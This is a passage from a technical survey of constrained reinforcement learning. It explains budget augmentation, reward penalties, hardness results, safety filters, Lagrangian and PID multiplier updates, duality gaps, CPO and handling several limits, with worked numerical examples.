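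Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes that exceeded the budget, but values of 10,000 and above increased it, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems in training. In a harder navigation task, a few episodes still exceeded the budget, so "with probability 1" describes the ideal solution and not every trained network.

Making the budget part of the state could also let a designer tighten the limit later without retraining. Sootla and colleagues trained one set of agents on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, and these agents kept within particular budgets that the researchers chose afterwards. The drawback is that each budget adds a variable to the state.

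Strict budgets also answer the objection to randomised policies. McMahan and Zhu show that for any randomised policy that obeys such a budget, some deterministic policy also obeys it and earns at least as much reward.

### Penalising only the episodes that overspend

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, use the same device for several kinds of limit. The agent sees its accumulated cost, and an episode with reward $R$ and cost $D$ scores

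$$\tilde R = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } D \le d \\ R - \lambda D & \text{if } D > d \end{cases}$$

This penalty applies only to episodes that exceed the budget, whereas an ordinary penalty applies to the costs of every episode. As $\lambda$ grows without bound, the budget becomes a strict limit. Other versions apply a fixed penalty when an episode exceeds the budget, or penalize only the excess. Penalizing only the excess corresponds to limiting the expected excess. Jiang and colleagues call this a CVaR limit, although it differs from the standard CVaR measure.

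A finite $\lambda$ can guarantee a probability limit, by a short argument. Let $R_{\max}$ be the best expected return with no limit and $R_{\text{strict}}$ the best under the strict budget. The strict policy never pays a penalty, so the best policy under the new score must total at least $R_{\text{strict}}$. Its expected return is at most $R_{\max}$, so its expected penalty is at most $R_{\max} - R_{\text{strict}}$. Each overspending episode pays more than $\lambda d$, and therefore

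$$\Pr(D > d) \le \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\text{strict}}}{\lambda d}$$

A policy can meet the limit without earning as much as the limit allows. Suppose the delivery robot from the earlier table may spend more than 12 seconds on the grass on at most 5% of trips. Driving straight across earns 60 points and takes 30 seconds on the grass, while cutting the bend earns 45 and takes 10. The best policy drives across on 5% of trips and averages 45.75 points. Under the penalty, the robot always drives across if $\lambda$ is below 0.5 and never does if it is above. No fixed $\lambda$ singles out the 5% mixture, for the same reason that no fixed weight singled out the right policy under an expected limit. Jiang and colleagues prove an exact equivalence for some versions, but only between a given $\lambda$ and *some* risk level, which may not be the one the designer wanted.

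The published version of *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (2024) compares the methods on a small network of routes. Two long routes each earn a reward of 8 at a cost of 5, and a short one earns 3 at a cost of 3. The cost limit is 4, so a strict budget allows only the short route. If every route must keep a probability of at least 0.1, an ordinary multiplier has to exceed about 2.5 before the agent favours the short route, while the penalty on overspending has to exceed only 1. Both then lead to the same policy, which earns an average reward of 4. Jiang and colleagues call the strict method, with its reward of 3, too conservative, but it gives a stronger guarantee because every episode stays within the limit. If the limit applies to the average cost instead, the agent could take a long route half the time and earn an average of 5.5.

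### Tasks that never end

Some tasks have no episodes, such as running a wireless transmitter that must hold down its average delay. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, adapt the budget device to limits on long-run averages. Here $z$ is a running debt. It rises when the cost of a step exceeds the permitted average and falls when the cost is below it. The agent's reward changes by a difference of potentials:

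$$\tilde r_t = R(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(z_t) - \Phi(z_{t+1})$$

The potential $\Phi$ is zero while the agent has no debt, then curves upwards, and beyond a debt of $W$ it rises linearly with slope $\Lambda$. With $W = 10$ and $\Lambda = 2$, for example, adding a little to a debt of 5 lowers the reward by about 1 point per unit, and adding to a debt of 10 or more lowers it by 2 points per unit. The penalty per unit of further violation thus grows with the debt, much as a multiplier would, but never exceeds $\Lambda$. Sauté's penalty, by contrast, is infinite in theory once the budget is used up. Yu and colleagues need a bounded penalty because their proof fails if a single step can bring an enormous reward or penalty.

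This resembles potential-based shaping, which can't enforce a rule because its final potential is usually zero. Here the final potential remains after the intermediate terms cancel, and the total is the ordinary reward minus $\Phi$ of the final debt. A policy that ends with a large debt therefore scores worse.

Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the reward lost while learning and the total violation grow no faster than $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, apart from logarithmic factors. A run 100 times as long has at most about ten times the total violation, so the average per step falls to a tenth. No algorithm can improve on this rate for both quantities at once. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, known rewards and costs, and a known margin by which some policy can satisfy the limit. Periods of low cost offset earlier violations in the total, so it suits limits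 on delays and power use better than limits on injuries.

### How hard the problems are to solve

If the designer knows exactly how the environment works, and it has finitely many states, an expected limit is the easy case. The unknowns are the entries $x(s,a)$ of the occupancy measure, and the problem is a linear program:

$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a) R(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, C_k(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\, d_k$$

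$$\text{and} \quad \sum_a x(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{\bar s,\bar a} P(s \mid \bar s,\bar a)\, x(\bar s,\bar a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) \ \text{ for every } s$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, and $\bar s$ and $\bar a$ are the previous state and action. The last condition means that the agent can be in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. Dividing $x(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in that state. Standard software solves such programs efficiently, at least when all the costs share one discount factor. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a theorem that even checking whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard when there are many different discount factors.

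The same essay proves the hardness result for deterministic policies by turning a classic puzzle into a CMDP. The puzzle is to decide whether a map of $N$ towns and one-way roads has a round trip that visits each town exactly once. Let the agent earn 1 point whenever it leaves the home town. Its discounted total is $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ only if it returns home every $N$ steps, and a deterministic policy that does so must visit every town in between. An upper and a lower limit can fix the total at this value. Any fast test for feasibility would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, and nobody knows a fast method for that.

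Strict budgets make the problem computationally hard even with a single state. McMahan and Zhu show this with the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. At each step the agent takes or leaves one item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. With two budgets, even finding a policy that obeys both is NP-hard. A small change in a strict budget can also cause a large change in the best achievable return. If the delivery robot's budget shrinks from 10 seconds to 9.9, it can no longer cut the bend on any trip, and its return drops from 45 to 30. Under an expected limit, the same change would lower its return by only 0.15.

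The problem is difficult because the agent might have to track many different cost totals. If all costs are whole seconds and the budget is 10, there are only 11 possible totals within budget. In other cases, rounding the costs can also reduce the number of totals, but it introduces a small error. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, used rounding to find nearly optimal deterministic policies efficiently under one limit, whether it applies to the expected cost, to every episode or at every moment.

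A follow-up extended this to several limits of different kinds, including limits on probability, which had lacked any efficient method for over a decade. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, lets the agent choose a separate budget for every state it might reach next. For an expected limit, the choice must satisfy

$$C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b_{s'} \le b$$

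where $b$ is the current budget and $b_{s'}$ the budget after moving to $s'$. If a step costs nothing and leads to either of two states with equal probability, a budget of 6 could become 10 in one and 2 in the other. In problems with finitely many states, the resulting policy earns at least as much as the best feasible one, and exceeds each limit by no more than a chosen $\epsilon$. For a probability limit, this means a slightly larger budget and a slightly higher chance of exceeding it. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can do without such slack in general. The number of limits must stay fixed, because the running time grows steeply with it.

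These algorithms need a complete model of the environment. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) extends budget tracking for expected limits to learning from recorded data. It replaces the plain tally with a budget that accounts for the expected future cost from the new state, so an unlucky turn doesn't use up the allowance as it would under a strict budget.

### Safe after training, or during it

Each of the five kinds of limit can apply only to the finished policy or to every policy the agent tries while learning. The difference hardly matters in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, but it matters a great deal for a robot that learns on a real campus. Sootla and colleagues state that Sauté doesn't address violations during training.

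Among the methods that Wachi and colleagues list for limits that apply on average, only one that learns by acting in its environment has a proof of safety during training. Of the eight they list for fixed conditions that must hold at every step, seven have such a proof. As Sootla and colleagues note, methods with these proofs often assume a partial model of the environment or a safe policy to start from, since an agent that knows nothing can't tell which first action is safe. Learning from existing records avoids this problem because the agent takes no actions until training is over.

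Mestres and colleagues propose an intermediate approach in which each update follows the direction that improves the reward as much as possible while satisfying a condition that limits the expected cost. If training starts with a safe policy, then with high probability the expected cost never exceeds the limit by more than a small margin. If it starts with an unsafe policy, the excess shrinks towards that margin. The margin depends on the bias in the cost estimates and the number of episodes used for each update.

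The safety guarantee from Mestres and colleagues requires many episodes per update. Suppose costs lie between −1 and 1, training takes 1,000 updates, and the designer wants 95% confidence with a sampling error of 0.01. One part of their formula then requires about 226,000 episodes per update, and another part grows with the number of parameters in the network. They acknowledge that their experiments did not meet this condition, and that the policies were safer in practice than the guarantee implies. The guarantee also concerns the expected cost of each policy, so individual training episodes may still be unsafe.

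### Filters that correct actions

A safety filter works on single actions instead of whole policies. It checks each action the agent proposes before the machine carries it out, and changes any that would make a violation unavoidable. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes a filter for racing cars that does this in real time, whatever algorithm proposes the actions.

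A safety filter must check more than whether the next action breaks a rule, because an action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which failure is inevitable (*Human-AI Safety*, 2024). Many filters therefore check whether a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, would still keep the agent safe after the action. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. If the filter checks every tenth of a second, the car travels 1 metre between checks, so the filter can let it continue while the obstacle is at least 11 metres away. If the obstacle is closer, the filter brakes. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs of this kind by the situations in which each does not intervene.

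A filter can protect an untrained agent, which no limit on the final policy can do, but it needs knowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning does not. *SEO* (2023), a paper on neural controllers, describes a filter that relies on estimates of the current state, a model of how the vehicle moves and a function that marks out the safe states. An error in any of these can make the filter fail. On a wet road where the same car brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres to stop, so a filter that waits until the obstacle is 11 metres away acts too late.

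According to the racing paper, many demonstrations of such methods involved small or nearly linear systems operating well within their physical limits. *Human-AI Safety* proposes extending filters to conversation. In its example, an assistant predicts that a user might put the wrong bowl in a microwave and specifies a microwave-safe one. This requires a model of what a person will do next, which is far harder to obtain than a braking distance.

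A filter also doesn't find the best policy, because it corrects one action at a time and the agent behind it may keep proposing routes that the filter has to interrupt. Mestres and colleagues give this as the reason for building the limit into training. The two approaches can be combined, with a filter as a backstop for a policy trained under a limit.

### Is an average the wrong limit for a catastrophe?

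Critics of expected-cost limits say that limits on averages suit routine costs, but that some harms should not happen at all. McMahan and Zhu write that nobody harmed by a policy would be reassured by its expected safety. Sootla and colleagues give the example of landing a plane, where a success rate of 99% may not be good enough.

The plane example is an argument about the size of the limit. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and costs are not discounted, then a limit of one in ten million on the expected cost is exactly as strict as the same limit on the probability of a crash. When the limit is zero, limiting the average is also equivalent to limiting individual episodes, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability 1. McMahan and Zhu themselves treat avoiding dangerous states as a limit of zero on the expected cost.

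The objection is right about costs that combine different harms. Suppose a scrape costs 1, a fatal crash costs 100, and the limit is an average of 1 per trip. A robot that scrapes something once on every trip meets the limit, and so does one that never scrapes anything but kills someone on one trip in a hundred. A limit of 1 on every single trip would rule out the fatal crashes, but so would giving them a separate cost with an average limit of zero.

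It is also right that an average over different circumstances can hide danger in some of them. A delivery robot could meet its limit overall but be dangerous on the one route that passes a school, much as the double-pendulum agents ran up costs from some starting positions. A separate limit for that route would help, and so would a strict budget, because it applies wherever the trip begins.

If every trip carries some risk of a crash, a strict ban on crashes would keep the robot at the depot, so the designer has to set an acceptable crash probability. In choosing it, the designer should consider the number of trips as well as the risk on each. At one crash per 10,000 trips, a fleet of 1,000 robots each making 20 trips a day would average two crashes a day.

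## How training adjusts the weights to meet a limit

Most learning algorithms maximise a single number, so they cannot work with a limit directly. Training with multipliers handles limits by repeatedly measuring each cost and correcting its weight. In the two-action problem, it can find the correct multiplier, 0.6, without the designer's help, but the final agent may still break the limit.

### Two alternating updates

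For a problem with $K$ limits, the Lagrangian is the return minus a charge for each cost above its limit:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k\,\big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big)$$

Solving the CMDP is the same as solving

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ L(\pi,\lambda)$$

For a fixed policy, the inner minimization chooses the multipliers that make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds a limit, $L$ falls without bound as that limit's multiplier grows. If the policy meets every limit, the smallest possible $L$ is its return $J_R(\pi)$, reached when every multiplier is zero. The outer maximization therefore rules out every infeasible policy and selects the feasible one with the highest return.

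Training approximates this by repeating two updates:

1. Improve the policy on the reward $R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$, keeping the multipliers fixed. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do this.
2. Measure each cost and correct its multiplier, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k)\big)$$

In the two-action problem, the risky action gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the safe action gives a reward of 0.4 and no cost, and the limit on cost is 0.2. Suppose the multiplier starts at zero, the step size is 0.5, and in every round the agent finds the best policy for the current multiplier, choosing the safe action if the two tie.

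| Round | Multiplier | Action | Cost minus limit | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Risky | +0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | Risky | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | Safe | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.7 | Safe | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | Safe (tie) | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | Risky | +0.8 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.9 | Safe | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0.8 | Safe | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 0.7 | Safe | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.6 | Safe (tie) | −0.2 | 0.5 |

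Rounds 6 to 10 then repeat forever. The agent takes the risk in one round out of five, so its average cost is 0.2 and its average return is (1 + 4 × 0.4)/5 = 0.52, the same as the best feasible policy.

The average cost meets the limit because the multiplier keeps a running tally of the excess. Adding up the updates over $N$ rounds, starting from zero, gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_C(\pi_n) - d\big) \le \frac{\lambda_{\text{final}}}{\eta N}$$

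In this example the multiplier never rises above 0.9, so after 1,000 rounds the average cost exceeds the limit by at most 0.0018. A similar bound holds in any problem where the multiplier stays bounded. But the final policy is still wrong. Stopping training after round 6 produces an agent that always takes the risk, and stopping after any of the next four rounds produces one that never does.

### Zero duality gap

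Swapping the order of the maximum and the minimum gives the dual problem:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} D(\lambda), \qquad D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$$

The dual is easier to solve because finding $D(\lambda)$ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and minimizing it involves only one unknown per limit. In the two-action problem, always taking the risk gives $L = 1 - 0.8\lambda$ and never taking it gives $L = 0.4 + 0.2\lambda$. $D$ is the larger of the two, a V-shaped curve whose lowest point is 0.52 at $\lambda = 0.6$.

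The lowest value of $D$ is never below the best feasible return, and the difference between them is called the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for a general class of policies. This justifies solving the dual, which is always convex, instead of the original problem.

Restricting the policies can create a gap. In the three-action version of the problem, the cautious action has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0.2. If randomising is forbidden, the best feasible return is 0.5, but the lowest value of $D$ is still 0.52, so the gap is 0.02. Neural networks also restrict the available policies, though Paternain and colleagues show that the gap is approximately zero if the network is flexible enough. Uncertainty about the environment can also create a gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization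 for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability lies within a range and the agent must prepare for the worst case. The gap is positive, and it disappears if the range shrinks to a single value.

Many results about multipliers also assume that some policy is strictly feasible, meaning that it keeps its cost below the limit by a margin $\zeta$. This assumption keeps the correct multiplier $\lambda^*$ from being infinite. Let $\bar\pi$ be the strictly feasible policy and $J_R^*$ the best feasible return. With a zero gap, no policy's total at $\lambda^*$ can exceed $J_R^*$, so

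$$J_R(\bar\pi) + \lambda^*\zeta \le J_R^*, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \lambda^* \le \frac{J_R^* - J_R(\bar\pi)}{\zeta}$$

In the two-action problem, the safe policy has a margin of 0.2, so the bound on the multiplier is (0.52 − 0.4)/0.2 = 0.6, which is the correct value. A narrower margin allows larger multipliers. If the limit is zero, there is no margin, and the multiplier cannot fall during training because costs are never negative.

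The final policy can be wrong even when the gap is zero and a strictly feasible policy exists, because policies can tie at the correct multiplier, as all policies do in the two-action problem. Guarantees for the alternating updates therefore usually apply to a mixture of all the policies from training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that an individual policy in such a mixture may break the limits badly.

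### Which variable should change slowly?

The standard advice is to update the policy quickly and the multiplier slowly, so that the policy is always nearly optimal for the current multiplier. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári argues that designers should do the reverse if they want the final policy to be right. A policy that adapts fully to each multiplier jumps between the extremes, as in the table. If the multiplier adapts fully to each policy instead, then in the two-action problem it rises when the agent takes the risk more than 20% of the time and falls when the agent takes it less often. The policy then moves towards 20% in small steps from either side.

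Szepesvári simulated both versions on a similar problem with one state and two actions, where the agent had to choose one particular action at least half of the time. The step sizes shrank in proportion to $1/k$ for the slow variable and $1/\sqrt{k}$ for the fast one, where $k$ is the number of updates. In each version, only the slow variable converged. With a slow multiplier, the policy kept swinging between always and never choosing the required action. The slow policy settled at choosing it half of the time, but took a long time and oscillated on the way. Szepesvári had not seen a complete analysis of the method.

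The standard advice still works in problems where each multiplier has a single best policy that changes smoothly with it. The vehicle that earns $\sqrt{v}$ at speed $v$ is an example, because a small change in the multiplier changes the best speed only slightly. A fast multiplier also has a practical drawback, since measuring a cost accurately takes many steps of experience. Roy and colleagues found that the multipliers overshot when they were updated frequently using large samples, many from earlier versions of the policy. They settled on one multiplier update every 2,000 steps and one policy update every 200.

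### Making the last policy converge

Another remedy is to remove the tie. Entropy measures how random a policy is, and for two actions it is $H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is largest when both are equally likely. If the agent receives a bonus of $\tau H(p)$, every multiplier has exactly one best policy:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\lambda - 0.6)/\tau}}$$

With $\tau = 0.1$ and the same step size of 0.5, the agent takes the risk 99.8%, 88.2%, 19.8% and 20.0% of the time in the first four rounds. The cycle is gone, and the multiplier settles at about 0.739, which is above 0.6 because it also has to offset the entropy bonus for randomness. A fixed multiplier of 0.739 would now select the right policy too. This is consistent with the earlier argument against fixed weights, because the entropy bonus depends on the whole policy and is not a fixed reward for each action.

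In larger problems, the bonus also makes the agent act randomly in states where one action is clearly best, which lowers the return. A smaller bonus reduces this loss but requires smaller multiplier steps. With $\tau = 0.01$, the multiplier in this example settles only if the step size is below 0.125.

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023) used a bonus of this kind in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, along with a term that discourages large multipliers. They believed they were the first to prove how fast the policy itself approaches the optimum when the policy and multiplier change at the same pace. Their second method removes the oscillation with "optimistic" gradients, which anticipate the next update by extrapolating from recent ones.

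Lu and colleagues improved on the known rates for problems with several limits. They count how many policy-gradient computations it takes to get within an error $\epsilon$ of both the best return and the limits. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number grows as follows:

| Method | Computations needed | Effect of halving the error |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly solve for the policy before each multiplier update | $1/\epsilon^2$ | 4 times the work |
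| One policy update per multiplier update | $1/\epsilon^5$ | 32 times |
| One policy update per multiplier update, from a good starting policy | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | About 11 times |

Many earlier proofs assumed that an episode could begin in any state, which is seldom true in practice. One proof avoided this assumption, but its method needed on the order of $1/\epsilon^{10}$ computations and the proof covered only episodes of fixed length. In a test on a constrained problem with two actions, a standard method kept oscillating, while the method from Lu and colleagues converged to the best return with no violation. Their proofs cover problems with finitely many states and, for larger problems, a simple class of policies. Lu and colleagues have not yet tested the method on large control tasks.

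### Damping the multiplier

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, approached oscillation as a problem in control engineering. A thermostat that responds only to the accumulated error will overshoot, because it keeps heating until a period of excess warmth has cancelled the earlier cold. The ordinary multiplier update behaves in the same way, since the multiplier is proportional to the accumulated excess cost. Engineers call this integral control, and they usually add two terms to it, one proportional to the current error and one to its rate of change. The combination is known as PID control. If $\xi_n = J_C(\pi_n) - d$ is the excess in round $n$, the multiplier becomes

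$$\lambda_{n+1} = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\xi_n + K_I\,I_n + K_D\,\Delta_n\big)$$

Here $I_n$ is the accumulated excess, which cannot fall below zero, and $\Delta_n$ is the increase in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the coefficients $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost falls from 60 to 40 to 26 over three rounds, so the excess is 35, then 15, then 1. With $K_I = 0.01$ and the other coefficients at zero, the multiplier is 0.35, then 0.50, then 0.51. It is highest when the cost has almost reached the limit, so the cost will probably keep falling well below 25. Adding $K_P = 0.01$ changes the multiplier to 0.70, 0.65 and 0.52, so it is now highest when the excess is largest and falls as the agent improves.

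PID control can reduce overshoot when the policy responds gradually, as neural networks usually do. It cannot solve the two-action problem for an agent that fully adapts in every round, because the agent still either always or never takes the risk at any multiplier other than 0.6.

Tests of PID control have had mixed results. Stooke and colleagues reported that it achieved the best performance up to then on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, and was less sensitive to settings. Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between PID and ordinary updates in their own tasks, despite extensive tuning. In one of them, a simulated driving task, PID reduced the mean cost per episode during training from 16.7 to 13.7, but the 99th percentile rose from 64 to 83. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this approach with a controller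 that estimates and compensates for disturbances, and that includes ordinary and PID updates as special cases.

### How sensitive are the results?

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these studies of multiplier settings, *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The extended version covers eight simulated tasks, four about navigation and four about running within a speed limit. For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 and plotted the resulting return and cost against the weight. They then trained new agents with the weight at which the plotted cost crossed the limit, and compared them with agents whose multipliers changed during training. Each setting had ten runs of 35 million steps. The 2,480 runs took about 57,000 hours on a single processor core.

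The table gives the average return and cost at the end of training for the running tasks, with a cost limit of 25.

| Simulated robot | Fixed weight: return (cost) | Ordinary updates: return (cost) | PID updates: return (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6) |
| Walker | 2,669 (3.0) | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,132 (29.8) |
| Half-cheetah | 2,862 (4.8) | 2,746 (22.3) | 2,965 (16.8) |
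| Ant | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) |

Although each fixed weight came from a search of 250 runs, the agents trained with fixed weights left most of their allowance under the limit unused. Three of the four robots also earned less reward than with either ordinary or PID updates. The ordinary updates came closest to the limit but exceeded it slightly on the ant, while the PID updates exceeded it on two robots.

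The averages also hide differences between runs. The half-cheetah's cost with PID varied by about 28 around a mean of 16.8, which is possible only if at least one run broke the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need.

In an earlier comparison on the four navigation tasks, ordinary updates matched the best fixed weight on two tasks and beat it on the other two. Spoor and colleagues attribute the gains to a very different learning trajectory. A multiplier that starts near zero lets the agent learn the task before the rule has much influence, whereas a fixed weight applies in full from the first step.

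The best method changed with the cost limit, sometimes within the same task. The paper attributes this to the slope of the Pareto front, which is the return the agent gives up for each unit of cost it avoids. Testing at a single limit can therefore be misleading, so the paper recommends at least two limits per task, such as 5 and 400 for the ant.

They tested PID with only one group of settings, in which the rate-of-change term was switched off, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well PID can perform. They conclude that PID replaces one stability problem with another, because its coefficients need careful tuning. Ordinary updates can have a similar problem. A high initial multiplier or step size can lead to low reward, and low values can lead to violations, according to *Lagrangian Methods* in the documentation of OmniSafe, a software library for this kind of training.

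The units of the cost also affect the size of each update. *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of another library, SafePO, uses an initial multiplier of 0.001, a step size of 0.035 and a limit of 25. Under the plain update formula, a measured cost of 50 would raise the multiplier to 0.876 in one step. If the designer counted the same cost in units a tenth as large, both the cost and the limit would be ten times higher, and the multiplier would jump to 8.751, although it should be a tenth of 0.876 to give the same penalty. Rescaling the costs before training avoids this problem.

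### Updating the multiplier after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept that the policy will keep switching and put the switching to use. Their agent receives the multipliers as part of its state, next to its ordinary observations. During training, it practises with many different multipliers and learns the best behaviour for each. After training, the network no longer changes, but the multipliers do:

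1. All multipliers start at zero.
2. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, using the behaviour it learned for the current multipliers.
3. It measures how far it exceeded or fell short of each requirement and updates the multipliers by the usual formula.
4. It returns to step 2 and continues for as long as it operates.

In the two-action problem, such an agent would follow the cycle in the table, taking the risk in one period out of five. In the monitoring problem, the multiplier for a neglected region would rise until the agent went there.

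The method's guarantee requires three assumptions: some policy meets every requirement with room to spare, the reward for each requirement stays within a distance $B$ of its target at every step, and the average measured in each period is an unbiased estimate of the long-run average. The agent then meets every requirement in the long run with probability 1, and its expected average reward is at most $\eta B^2/2$ below the best possible, where $\eta$ is the step size. In the two-action problem, $B$ is 0.8 and the best possible average reward is 0.52, so a step size of 0.5 guarantees at least 0.52 − 0.16 = 0.36, and a step size of 0.05 guarantees at least 0.504. The guarantee applies to the agent's behavior over time, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues stress that one cannot stop the updates and keep the current policy.

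For a given multiplier, the limit shifts the reward by the same amount whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect which behaviour is best. A designer could therefore change the limit after training without retraining the network, provided the agent was trained with the multipliers that the new limit requires. However, the agent needs a working cost detector for as long as it operates, and it corrects a violation only after it has happened. In the example, it takes the risk in both of the first two periods. Correcting violations late may be acceptable for energy use or delays, but hardly for injuries.

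*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* also adjusts a multiplier at deployment, up to a maximum that depends on the environment. On average, the multiplier peaked at between a quarter and just under half of this maximum on the training tasks, then declined slowly. It peaked within the first three episodes in the navigation and speed-limit tasks, and around the tenth in DarkRoom.

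### Steps that stay within the limit

Constrained policy optimisation, or CPO, which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel introduced in 2017, builds the limit into every update of the policy. It relies on a trust region, which is a cap on how much one update may change the policy. Within that region, simple linear estimates of the return and the cost are reasonably accurate. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the policy network and $\theta_n$ for their current values, each update solves

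$$\max_\theta\ g^\top(\theta - \theta_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_n) + b^\top(\theta - \theta_n) \le d \quad \text{and} \quad \text{distance}(\theta,\theta_n) \le \delta$$

where $g$ and $b$ are the directions in which the return and the cost increase fastest. If no step inside the trust region meets the limit, the algorithm takes one that only reduces the cost.

If each update in the two-action problem can change the probability of taking the risk by at most 5 percentage points, an agent that starts at zero moves to 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, then stops because any further increase would break the limit. An agent that starts at 50% comes down to 20% in steps of the same size. Both reach the right randomised policy without cycling, because the limit directly controls the size of the last step.

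The two-action problem is linear, so the estimates are exact. With a neural network they contain errors, and an update meant to stay within the limit may exceed it. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark that compares safe learning methods on many kinds of simulated robot, found that methods of the CPO type kept rewards nearly as high as training without limits but sacrificed safety, particularly on robots with many joints. Lagrangian methods were generally the safest, although they learned the task poorly with robot arms. In the driving task from Sootla and colleagues, CPO averaged a cost of 16.8 per episode during training, against 19.9 for an agent with no limit. *Embedding Safety into RL* presents a later variant that changes how the algorithm measures distance between policies, so that the trust region contains only safe policies.

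### Several limits at once

Multipliers can interfere with one another and with the task. To prevent the collapse that an impossible rule had caused, Roy and colleagues normalised the multipliers with a softmax function, which turns any set of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k$$

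Training now adjusts the numbers $z_k$ and keeps $a_0$ fixed. The ratio of a rule's weight to the main reward's weight, $\lambda_k/\lambda_0 = e^{z_k - a_0}$, has no upper limit, so a rule can still outweigh the reward by any factor. But no weight can exceed 1, so a single rule can't cause ever larger changes to the policy. For a single limit, SafePO gets the same effect by dividing the combined learning signal by $1 + \lambda$.

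Normalisation keeps training stable, but it can leave the main reward with almost no weight. If there are five rules, each with $z_k$ two units above $a_0$, the main reward's weight is $1/(1 + 5e^2)$, or about 2.6%. This helps explain why the agent with five rules obeyed them all but never learned to reach its goal. It had found a trivial way to comply, and to do better it would have had to break some rules temporarily.

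Roy and colleagues countered this by adding a 99% success requirement with its own multiplier, which rises whenever the agent falls short. With this requirement, the agent learned to reach the goal first and satisfied the other rules later.

Success is a rare signal early in training, so they also tied the success constraint to the main reward, which gives small bonuses for getting closer to the goal. The weight on the reward became the larger of $\lambda_0$ and the success multiplier. In the example above, adding success as a sixth requirement at the same level as the other five would raise the reward's share from 2.2% to 16.3%. Agents trained this way learned the task much faster than with the success constraint alone. The method also worked with four rules on a much larger map with buildings, tunnels and uneven ground, where the agent had to succeed in 80% of episodes and training took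 up to 50 million steps.

The designer must choose the success rate carefully. Roy and colleagues note that a demanding rate gives the task priority during training, while a lenient one only helps the agent get past its first trivial solution. If no agent can achieve the rate while obeying the other rules, no policy is feasible, and normalisation would not fix this.

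## Several objectives under several limits

So far the delivery robot's only task has been to arrive quickly. Suppose it should also save its battery. There may then be no single best policy, even among those that obey every rule, because one route is faster and another uses less power.

Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2022), in *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework*, treat each reward and each cost in such a problem as a separate objective. A constrained multi-objective Markov decision process has $N$ rewards and $M$ costs, with a limit on each cost. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

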